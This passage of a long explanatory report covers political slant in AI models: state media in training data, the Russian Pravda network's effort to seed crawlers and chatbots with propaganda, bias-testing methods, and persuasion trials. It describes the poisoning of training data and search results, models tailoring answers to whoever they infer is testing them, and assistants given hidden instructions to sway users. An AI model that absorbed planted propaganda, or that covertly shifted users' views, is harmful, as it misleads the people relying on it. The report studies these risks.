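| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

A high figure does not always mean that the local government dominates. Radio Free Asia, a US government-funded outlet that has published in Uyghur, counts as a controlled outlet here, so the Uyghur pages may include text from both Beijing and Washington.

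Li and colleagues counted pages on state media outlets' own websites and found that they account for 0.2% of Chinese-language pages. The *Nature* study also counted copies on other sites and found that 1.64% of Chinese-language pages in CulturaX matched state text. A count of official websites can therefore miss most of a government's text.

In English, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Over the same period, state media fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages, so controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%. Their share of state media pages rose sharply at the end of the period, mostly because independent publishers began blocking crawlers in 2024. When a broadcaster blocks crawlers to protect its work, it also leaves governments with a larger share of the news that models can learn from.

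Li and colleagues also tested retrieval. They gave four models articles from state media and asked which country owned each of 251 disputed territories, in the claimants' languages and in English. The articles moved answers towards the claims of the country that published them. Answers differed most between languages when a model received only one country's English-language articles, written for foreigners. Articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent, but these answers agreed least with Wikipedia, which the researchers used to measure accuracy. Wikipedia is a debatable standard for disputed territories, and the models, which included GPT-4o, were old by October 2026.

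### The Pravda network

The strongest evidence that anyone is trying to influence AI this way comes from Russia. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and officials in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency, traced it to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that it published 3.6 million articles in 2024. One of its English sites averaged only 955 visitors a month, so researchers suspect the network is meant for web crawlers. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI".

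NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reported that Dougan's promise was coming true. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. It put each claim to them as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in about 34% of the 450 answers, refuted it in 48% and gave no clear response in the rest. But only 56 answers linked to Pravda articles, and the network copies its claims from other sources, so many of the repeated falsehoods may have come from elsewhere.

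*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a study in a Harvard journal on misinformation, found a much smaller effect. The researchers ran 13 prompts repeatedly on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, collecting 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited Pravda sites, usually describing the claim as unverified or disputed. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. Nearly all the citations appeared in answers to questions about obscure details that no reputable outlet had covered, a gap known as a data void. The researchers also criticised NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, publishing too little of its method and counting some claims that the chatbots had flagged as doubtful.

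These results are compatible. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, points out that propaganda does best on subjects where little else is available. Such a data void may explain why a chatbot cites Pravda, but it doesn't rule out manipulation, because a propagandist can create a void by inventing an event that no real journalist has reported.

For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit that rates news sites, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but had little or no mainstream coverage. Both repeated the claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Of the answers that repeated it, 48% of Mistral's and 28% of Claude's presented it as true. GDI also asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. Mistral's answers ranged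 from a flat yes to saying there was no evidence. GDI chose only questions of this kind, so most users would see such answers far less often.

The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six of the answers supported or amplified the claims and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

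All of these tests concern assistants that can search the web, and a developer can block a website from search within hours. Text in the training data is harder to remove. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. The archive held 37 pages from the main English Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Those pages are a tiny share of the roughly two billion items in each monthly release, though they could matter more on subjects that few others write about. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) also found Pravda links among Wikipedia's sources, which gives the network another way into training data.

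DFRLab could not test whether models had learned from Pravda, because the largest suitable model, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text from before most of the articles appeared. It tested older propaganda instead. Given the first sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. It could not do this for articles from another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. Common Crawl saved mostly empty pages from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, because its websites load their text with JavaScript, which the crawler does not run. DFRLab predicts that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models, but its failed examples show that getting pages into the archive is not enough to influence a model.

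### State text or deliberate restriction?

State text in the training data best explains why ChatGPT and Claude describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese. Their developers do not need Beijing's approval for the versions they offer outside China, and have no obvious reason to flatter it only in Chinese. Some of the difference may still come from what Chinese speakers sincerely think. Training on ordinary Chinese web pages also made Llama's answers somewhat more favourable, but censors remove criticism from those pages too, so the experiment cannot separate sincere opinion from the effects of censorship.

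Deliberate restriction better explains the refusals, since Pan and Xu found that Chinese models refused far more often than foreign ones, even in English. It also helps explain why DeepSeek's answers differ so much from those of American models. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 gave a more pro-Chinese answer than GPT-4o to 99% of their questions, in English as well as Chinese. If the only cause were Chinese text on the web, which both companies can collect, the gap should have been much smaller in English.

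In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Communist Party talking points much more often in Chinese than in English. The difference could come from Chinese websites or from stricter political training in Chinese.

### What developers can filter

The simplest defence is a list of blocked websites. The EU already requires one in some cases, because it banned the distribution of RT, Sputnik and other Russian state outlets after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Most chatbots still give users access to material from sanctioned outlets, according to a Reporters Without Borders investigation described in The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

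Even a list that developers enforce may not change the answers much. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. The list cut the number of answers whose searches returned those sites from 30 of 34 to one. But about as many answers agreed with the false claim either way (10 and 13 of 34). The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, but the same claims can also appear on unlisted sites. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,183 search results in nine languages, which trained readers checked for Russian propaganda. A blocklist missed most of the pages that supported the propaganda, because many were on mainstream websites. Language models that read the pages did better, but the best scored only 0.73 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Smaller models often mistook a page about a propaganda claim for one that endorsed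 it.

A developer that trains its own model can also remove text by subject. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for a model covering 34 European languages. The company first blocked websites known for disinformation, including those under EU sanctions. The remaining Russian text contained a lot of anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so the team used software to sort it into 200 topics and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

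The team's reason was that Russian law punishes public opposition to the war with up to 15 years in prison. Russians' published writing about the war therefore reflects what they are allowed to say, and a model trained on it would learn the state's view as if it were the public's. Bergmanis and colleagues describe blocking sanctioned websites as a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice.

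That defence does not cover the deleted topics, which no law required the company to remove. The method selects text by subject rather than position, so it would also have deleted an exiled journalist's report on the war if the software had put it in a group marked for deletion. The model's answers about the war then depend more on text in other languages, which has its own slant. Chinese developers also screen their training data for text that their government considers harmful. Tilde published its criteria and reasons, so others can dispute them, but it still had to decide which political text its model should not learn from. Leaving the Russian text in would have been a political choice too, because Russian censors had already decided what it left out.

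Tilde also applied the topic filter only to Russian, because it reasoned that writers in the model's other languages can express a range of views. Those languages include Serbian and Turkish. In Li and colleagues' data, state media supply about 7% of Serbian web pages in Latin script and 3.4% of Turkish ones, mostly from controlled outlets. Because Serbian text was scarce, Tilde trained on what it had slightly more than twice, which would have repeated any state text that its blocklist missed.

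Tilde has not tested the model for political bias, so nobody knows whether the filtering worked, and it may not be safe to assume that it did. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) asked models that developers had adapted for Ukrainian or Russian users about Russian disinformation. In Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted the false claims least and the Russian-oriented one rejected them most strongly.

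## How is political slant measured, and what do the tests show?

Anyone who tests a model for political bias, including Tilde, first has to decide what an unbiased answer looks like. Researchers, newspapers and developers have used at least five standards, and a model can meet one while failing another.

### Five standards for one question

One standard for political balance is whether an answer presents both sides. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) tested six models for the *Washington Post* and counted an answer as balanced if it included both a left-leaning and a right-leaning position. For example, a balanced answer to "Should the United States keep the death penalty?" might mention retribution for murder and the risk of executing an innocent person.

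Another standard is the midpoint of public opinion. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), for example, compared ChatGPT's answers with those of the average American. Gallup has found for decades that most Americans support the death penalty, so a model that matched the public would lean towards keeping it. The *Post* would have scored its answer as slanted if it gave only the arguments in favour.

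A model's answers could instead follow expert evidence. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that existing studies did not show whether executions deter murder. Answers that reported this finding would weaken an argument that supporters of the death penalty often use, but the evidence cannot settle whether a murderer deserves to die.

The standard of mirrored treatment requires a model to handle opposite requests alike. For example, a model passes if it writes equally good essays for and against the death penalty, even if it favors one side when asked for its own view. Finally, a model can decline to take a side. Gemini did this when Brookings gave it political quizzes, replying that as an AI it had no political beliefs or preferences.

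Many scholars consider neutrality impossible because a middle position is still a position. Schaul notes that they also argue a middle position tends to benefit the stronger side. Americans still seem to want balance. In a study by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party's views. But a government that demands neutrality without saying which standard it means can find fault with almost any answer about the death penalty.

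### Quizzes, and who seems to be asking

Political quizzes are the most common outside test. Brookings gave seven chatbots the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements to agree or disagree with, and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center. The researchers told each chatbot to pick one of the listed answers and repeated the instruction up to five times if it refused. Quizzes are easy to score and repeat in later years, but few people use a chatbot this way. Different quizzes can also give conflicting results. Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass, while Pew's quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal".

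The answers also depend on who the user appears to be. For *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put three sets of survey questions to six leading models and collected 30,990 responses. When the models had no information about the user, all six leaned left. On 500 questions that divide Americans by party, their answers were closer to those of Democrats 70–77% of the time. That figure fell to 14–43% when the researchers added one sentence in which the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. When the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85–93%.

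In a follow-up, the researchers asked the models which option the questioner wanted to hear. When the questioner's identity wasn't stated, the models named the Democratic option 75% of the time. Asked to describe the questioner, they nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that tests partly measure how a model adapts to whoever it infers is testing it. They don't dismiss the left lean, which appeared on all three tests. A user who never mentions politics may well receive the left-leaning answer, but an assistant that remembers earlier conversations could give a conservative user a quite different one.

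### Ratings, mirrored requests and graders

Researchers can measure slant without quizzes by asking people from both parties to rate ordinary answers. The Dartmouth and Stanford study did this with a nationally representative sample of 10,000 Americans. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) reports that nearly all of the 24 models in that study had a significant left-leaning slant. These ratings measure what readers perceive, so an accurate statement can count as slanted if enough people dislike it. According to Stanford's business school, surveys of this size cost too much to run regularly, and AI cannot yet predict users' perceptions accurately enough to replace the surveys.

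Testers can use mirrored prompts to measure slant without deciding which answer is right. They ask a model for the best case for a Republican health policy, then for a Democratic one, and compare the quality of the two responses. But they learn little about default narratives this way, because each request already names a side. The Swedish election study suggests that a model could pass a mirrored test and still favour one party whenever the user expressed no preference.

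Testers can also let the model answer freely and have someone grade the text. This comes closest to ordinary use, but the grader may be slanted too. Khetan and Khetan checked three AI graders with a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced response, on a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left). The left-leaning response averaged 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5, so the graders could tell them apart but placed the balanced one left of centre. Seven of the eight models in the main test scored between about 25 and 39. Part of their apparent lean may have come from the graders, but one balanced response is too little to calculate a correction from.

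### The *Washington Post* test and its replication

In June 2026, the *Post* asked six models 30 political questions from the Dartmouth and Stanford study. A system prompt limited each answer to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. A reporter marked each answer as containing left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. To check for random variation, the *Post* asked every question five times and had an OpenAI model sort the answers. The OpenAI model's labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases.

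GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. The other results in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* were 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Gab's Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Arya's result is surprising because Gab, a right-wing social network, built it to be conservative, and Brookings had found it the most conservative chatbot on both quizzes. Gab may have changed the model between the two tests, or Arya may give conservative answers when it has to choose an option but not when it writes an argument.

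OpenAI told Schaul that it could not replicate the findings. Anthropic objected that most people do not use Claude under such conditions and that Claude usually has more room for context. An independent replication, posted on an online forum with code and data, tested how much the conditions mattered. It first reproduced the *Post*'s method and got similar results, then removed the method's restrictions one at a time. The table shows the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments.

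| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| *Post*'s published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the *Post*'s system prompt | Similar to the *Post*'s result | 38.0% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Without the system prompt or "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The word limit has an obvious effect, since 30 words leave little room for a second argument. The author expected the reading level to explain most of the rest, but another instruction, "Do not give the essay a title", seemed to matter more, though the difference between the two was within the margin of error. The word "essay" may have led the models to argue for one side, as essays often do.

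The last row of the table needs more caution because the questions changed. The author kept only those on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. Judging by the percentages, this left 19 of the 30 questions. One it removed was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Few Republicans favour that, so an answer against it is weak evidence of a left-wing slant. But GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions were no more balanced than before. The rule also uses public opinion to decide which questions are open, and a government might care most about a question on which few people agree with it.

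Counting the arguments in an answer can also miss a preference, so GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored the answers again under stricter rules, with no system prompt or fringe questions. Of GPT-5.5's answers, 72.6% showed at least some preference for the left, although only 21.1% failed to present right-leaning arguments properly. Of Claude's answers, 29.5% showed at least some preference for the left, and all gave right-leaning views serious consideration. Judged overall, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were at least somewhat left of centre, including 10.5% that were solidly left. Claude's were 81.1% even-handed and 15.8% centre-left. OpenAI and Anthropic models were grading their own companies' models, but the author checked samples by hand and almost always agreed with the scores.

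GPT-5.5 still shows a political lean under these rules, but a much milder one than the headline figure of 80% suggests. The *Post*'s figure comes from very short answers to a particular set of questions. The replication tested longer answers, but without the system prompts that companies add to their own apps, so neither test reproduces what a ChatGPT or Claude user sees.

Readers of the replication criticised both tests. One pointed out that a model could always mention both sides and still recommend the left-wing policy whenever it had to choose, which would not be neutral. Another suggested testing whether a model follows evidence as far toward right-wing conclusions as toward left-wing ones, because users are less likely to notice a bias in reasoning than a missing argument. A third doubted that scoring exactly in the middle of a political scale would be neutral, since it could reflect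 a preference for centrism. The Decoder objects to the left-right scale itself, arguing that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or universal human rights.

### What developers measure

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, whose wording ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A GPT-5 model grades the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason. The worst older model scored 0.138, and GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Answers were least objective when the questions used charged liberal wording.

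OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses presumably have nothing to do with politics, so the figure does not measure how often political answers are biased. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users received ten answers a week, 0.01% would be 1.2 million answers a week. The test leaves out web search.

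Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of mirrored prompts on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each pair of responses was similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The comparison was not entirely equal because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their companies' system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic says such prompts can make an appreciable difference.

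A model can treat two requests alike and still give a one-sided response to each. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its responses, the highest share of any model in the test. Leaving out opposing views is not necessarily a fault, because many of the prompts asked for a persuasive case.

GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar test agreed only 85% of the time. Both models could still be making the same mistake. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

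Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so others can repeat or adapt the test. OpenAI published its definitions and some examples, but Brookings found no way to reproduce its work. Anthropic still assesses newer Claude models for political even-handedness. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, has a section on this. None of these tests would catch every change a government might want. Anthropic's test focuses on US politics and single exchanges, so a changed answer about a foreign war or a territorial dispute might not affect its score.

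### Criticising kings and presidents

In the Oversight Board's tests, refusal rates averaged 34% for countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% for freer ones. These averages cover only two of the seven kinds of request tested, those for a protest flyer and for a satirical limerick. The Board sent the requests in March 2026, repeating each five times, and analysed 13,524 responses. It switched off the hosting companies' content filters, so the refusals came from the models.

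The models behind these averages differed widely. Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of these requests about the restrictive countries and 1% about the freer ones, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0%. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, refused 30% and 4%, so its gap was no wider than those of the two American models. GPT-5.2 refused almost the same share for both groups, 24% and 23%.

Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of the requests about Taiwan's leaders and institutions, compared with 47.5% for the other four free places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% and 7.5%, respectively. Speech laws do not explain the difference, since Taiwan strongly protects free speech. Taiwan may appear in training text mostly as a delicate subject, which could make a model cautious about anyone who governs it, but the Board could not determine the cause.

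The refusals did not amount to praise for authoritarian rulers. When the Board asked for a yes-or-no opinion, models declined equally often for both groups of countries, and those that answered were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries, usually because of the danger or legal risk. That advice could protect someone in Bangkok, but it is less useful to an exile in Sydney who wants a flyer.

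Most models refused flyers more often than limericks. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (September 2026) found a similar pattern in Chinese models when it varied the features of a request separately. Refusals depended more on whether the text could help people act together than on whether it criticised the government. The models also refused some requests to organise peaceful support for the government. A test that looks only for pro-government or anti-government slant would miss this pattern.

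### What would point to a government?

To attribute a slant to a government, researchers need a comparison in which the government's demand varies and as little as possible changes besides.

The most direct comparison is between Brookings' quiz results, from about late 2025, and those of a 2024 study that used the same wording. Brookings found no evidence that mainstream chatbots had become meaningfully more conservative as politics in Washington changed. Grok was the exception, and its owner's public complaints explain that shift at least as well as anything the government did. The result is reassuring but limited, because Brookings was comparing different generations of models, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer, and the test came before most of the federal purchasing rules took effect.

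Claude did change in one respect. Claude Sonnet 4 had regularly answered the quiz questions, adding context about the debate, but Sonnet 4.5, released two months after the executive order on "woke AI", refused far more often. In November, Anthropic published its even-handedness test and said it had updated Claude's system prompt with instructions to be even-handed. Fortune (2025) noted that this came as the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign. The timing is consistent with political pressure, but Anthropic says it had trained Claude on related principles since early 2024 and had reported on political bias since February 2025, five months before the order. The order may have sped up a policy the company already had, or it may have made no difference.

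There seems to be no later published test that compares answers to the same questions before and after a federal demand. The *Post* ran its test almost a year after the order, but only once. That test can't serve as a follow-up to the earlier Dartmouth and Stanford study either, because that study allowed longer answers, and the replication showed how much length matters.

A better test would save answers before a rule takes effect, since developers withdraw old models and outsiders cannot go back to question them. It would keep the questions, answer length, system prompt and apparent user the same, and repeat each question many times. It would also include topics that the rule does not mention. The 2025 order names race and sex but not taxation, for instance. Suppose the share of left-leaning answers fell from 60% to 40% on race and sex, and from 60% to 55% on taxation. The difference between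 the two changes is

(60 − 40) − (60 − 55) = 15 percentage points

A general effort to make the model more balanced would not easily explain those 15 points. However, a company might have made the change to please customers who agreed with the government. The test would therefore be much stronger if a model from a developer not subject to the rule showed no such difference.

The Decoder uses similar reasoning about Grok, which gave left-leaning answers on many topics but an exclusively right-leaning one on transgender rights. That answer matched Musk's stated position, and The Decoder infers that someone had intervened. One answer is weak evidence, but a departure from a model's usual slant on exactly the subject a powerful person cares about is the kind of pattern to look for.

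Comparing versions of one model can show which part of the system produces a slant. The *New York Times* did this with Grok's system prompts. The most useful comparison would be between a developer's public model and the one it supplies to federal agencies, but outsiders can't see the federal versions or the government's own tests. Differences between languages help detect state-produced text in training data, although stricter training in one language can produce the same differences.

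Comparisons by country of origin give mixed results. *AuAu* (2026) tested 17 models for authoritarian tendencies and found that a model's origin did not predict them. A short authoritarian system prompt greatly strengthened these tendencies in all but two models, so whoever writes the prompt may matter more than where the developer is based. Lijffijt and De Bie (2025) and a colleague's team asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in six languages. They counted both refusals and answers that left out or played down key facts. Some of this appeared everywhere, but it was mostly tailored to each developer's home audience. The two findings are compatible if governments or home markets affect a model's answers about particular people more than its general authoritarian tendencies.

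*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* tests this most cleanly, because it gave models the same political request and changed only the country. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional country. Neither general caution nor weaker ability explains that difference. Simple averages by the models' country of origin were less reliable, because they depended on which models were included.

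## Do default answers change what people believe?

Randomised trials show that slanted answers can change people's opinions even when the model hasn't been told to persuade, but usually only slightly. The largest published effects come from models that researchers instructed to persuade, so they are a poor guide to the effect of ordinary default narratives.

### Models told to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest trials, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) and later published in *Science*. They recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and had 19 models argue for set positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, they ended up an average of 9.4 points closer to the model's position.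 Those who had initially disagreed moved 15.2 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. About 30% of the factual claims made by the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions were wrong, compared with 16% on average. But one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up, so the errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion. A default narrative is also a selection of facts, so it could plausibly influence readers without stating anything false.

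*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments during real election campaigns in which people were randomly assigned to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, people who had talked to the pro-Harris model were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Kamala Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump model. The pro-Trump model produced a gap of 2.2 points in Donald Trump's favour. In Canada and Poland in 2025, the equivalent gaps were about 6 to 10 points. The model supporting Pierre Poilievre in Canada raised his support by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence. About a third of the persuasive effect remained more than a month later.

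These conditions differ from everyday use. Participants in the election trials knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would choose to have long, fact-filled political conversations outside a paid survey. Persuasion may not require a conversation, though. The British results imply that reading a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by about 7 points, compared with about 10 for talking to it. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one.

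### Models that only carry a slant

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a default narrative. In the study, 1,912 Americans read short accounts of two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read summaries that GPT-4o had written as a "historian and teacher", with no instruction to take a side. They then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

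Wikipedia readers averaged 3.47 and GPT-4o readers 3.57. The difference of 0.1 is statistically significant but small, at 2.5% of the scale's range, and it could reflect a slant in Wikipedia's account rather than GPT-4o's. The researchers also had GPT-4o write deliberately liberal and conservative versions while keeping the facts accurate. Readers of the liberal version averaged 3.67 and readers of the conservative version 3.36, a gap of 0.31 that must come from emphasis and framing. That gap is a better guide to what a government could gain by changing a default, since it compares two versions of the same account. However, the conservative version had a statistically significant effect only on readers who were already conservative.

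AI summaries on search results pages had a somewhat larger effect. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock results pages on four debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms, and others had no summary. The summaries moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary), compared with 0.14 for GPT-4o's default history. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle. Support for related policies was harder to move, and only the summaries about harms changed it significantly.

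A slanted assistant can also influence decisions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans used a version of GPT-3.5 that was neutral or had hidden instructions to be liberal or conservative. In one task, participants divided a city's budget between four services and then discussed their choices with the assistant. Democrats who got the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who got the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points. In another task, participants asked about unfamiliar political topics, and their opinions often shifted towards the assistant's slant even though only about 6% had asked what it thought. The hidden instructions made these assistants more one-sided than most commercial defaults,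 and the sample was small.

Writing with a slanted assistant may have a similar effect. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026) reproduces an abstract describing two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI tool suggested biased ways to complete their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the tool's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that the shift was roughly half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even among people who did not accept the suggested text.

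Only one of these trials compared several commercial models in their default form. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Most discussed policy proposals, while a control group discussed travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views, but there was no significant overall difference between the models' effects. This is some evidence, though not strong, that choosing one mainstream assistant over another matters less than tests of their slant suggest. Each combination of model and topic had only about 43 people, too few to detect a small difference. The topics included taxes, energy and chatbot design, but not the territorial disputes or human rights questions on which DeepSeek's answers differ most from those of American models.

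The average shifts in opinion tended to go in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens read balanced briefings, question experts and discuss an issue. A change of opinion after talking to an assistant therefore does not by itself show manipulation, since people may have learned something. None of these trials used an answer that a government had altered, and those that tested slanted text measured opinions only shortly afterwards.

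### Noticing a slant, and warning about it

Many people miss even a strong slant. In the budget and topic experiments, 54% of those who had a biased assistant recognised the bias when asked afterwards. Those who recognised it were influenced about as much as those who did not. People who said they knew more about AI than most were somewhat less affected, but only in some comparisons. Both results are tentative, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice bias or know about AI. In the writing experiments, most participants considered the biased suggestions reasonable.

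Warnings have worked better against models that argue openly. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. All participants then talked to a model that tried to change their view on a political issue. The warning cut the change in attitudes by about 48%. Telling people which side the model would take made no significant further difference, and the warnings did not significantly reduce their general trust in AI.

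Warning people that an AI assistant is biased against their party can make it less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest version of this message reduced the correction's effect on their beliefs by 28%. Participants who saw it also argued more with the model and trusted AI less. A politician who calls an assistant "woke" may therefore make supporters less likely to be persuaded by its answers, including accurate corrections, even if the answers stay the same.

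In the writing experiments, by contrast, warnings about possible bias did not meaningfully reduce the effect, according to Particle.news. Perhaps people can resist an argument once they recognise it, but have nothing obvious to resist when a tool suggests how to finish their sentence. A default narrative also looks like information rather than argument, so a general warning on a chatbot's website may protect users less than the persuasion trials suggest.

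### What films did to their audiences

US Navy enlistments rose 8.3%, from 87,593 to 94,878, in the fiscal year *Top Gun* was released, then fell 2.1% the next year, according to Navy records. The best-known claim about a military film is that *Top Gun* raised Navy recruitment by 500% in 1986. AAP FactCheck, an Australian fact-checking service, traced that figure to a 2004 book that applied it only to would-be naval aviators and cited no source.

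Even the 8.3% is weak evidence of an effect. The fiscal year began in October 1985 and the film opened in May 1986, so more than half of that year's recruits had probably enlisted before its release. American aircraft also bombed Libya that April, and a U.S. Navy history page credits the combination of the film and that operation with helping recruitment. FLYING's *U.S. Navy, Air Force Banking On Top Gun* reports that neither service has data to support the larger claims. The film may well have made more people consider a naval career, but enlistment totals don't show how much of the increase came from the film rather than from news, pay or the job market.

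During the Second World War, researchers working for the US Army showed *The Battle of Britain*, a government film, to some units of soldiers and compared them with units that had not seen it. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield reported in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949) that the film taught soldiers facts and changed some opinions on matters it covered directly, but had little or no effect on their motivation to serve.

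Michelle Pautz (2015) surveyed people before and after they watched *Argo* or *Zero Dark Thirty*, two films about the CIA made with its help. Between a fifth and a quarter of viewers changed their answers to various questions about government, often in its favour. But some people would answer differently the second time even without seeing a film, so a before-and-after comparison can overstate a film's effect. Todd Adkins and Jeremiah Castle (2014) avoided this problem by randomly assigning students to different films. Those who saw *The Rainmaker*, a drama about an insurer that refuses to pay for a patient's treatment, became more supportive of liberal health policies, and the effect was still there two weeks later.

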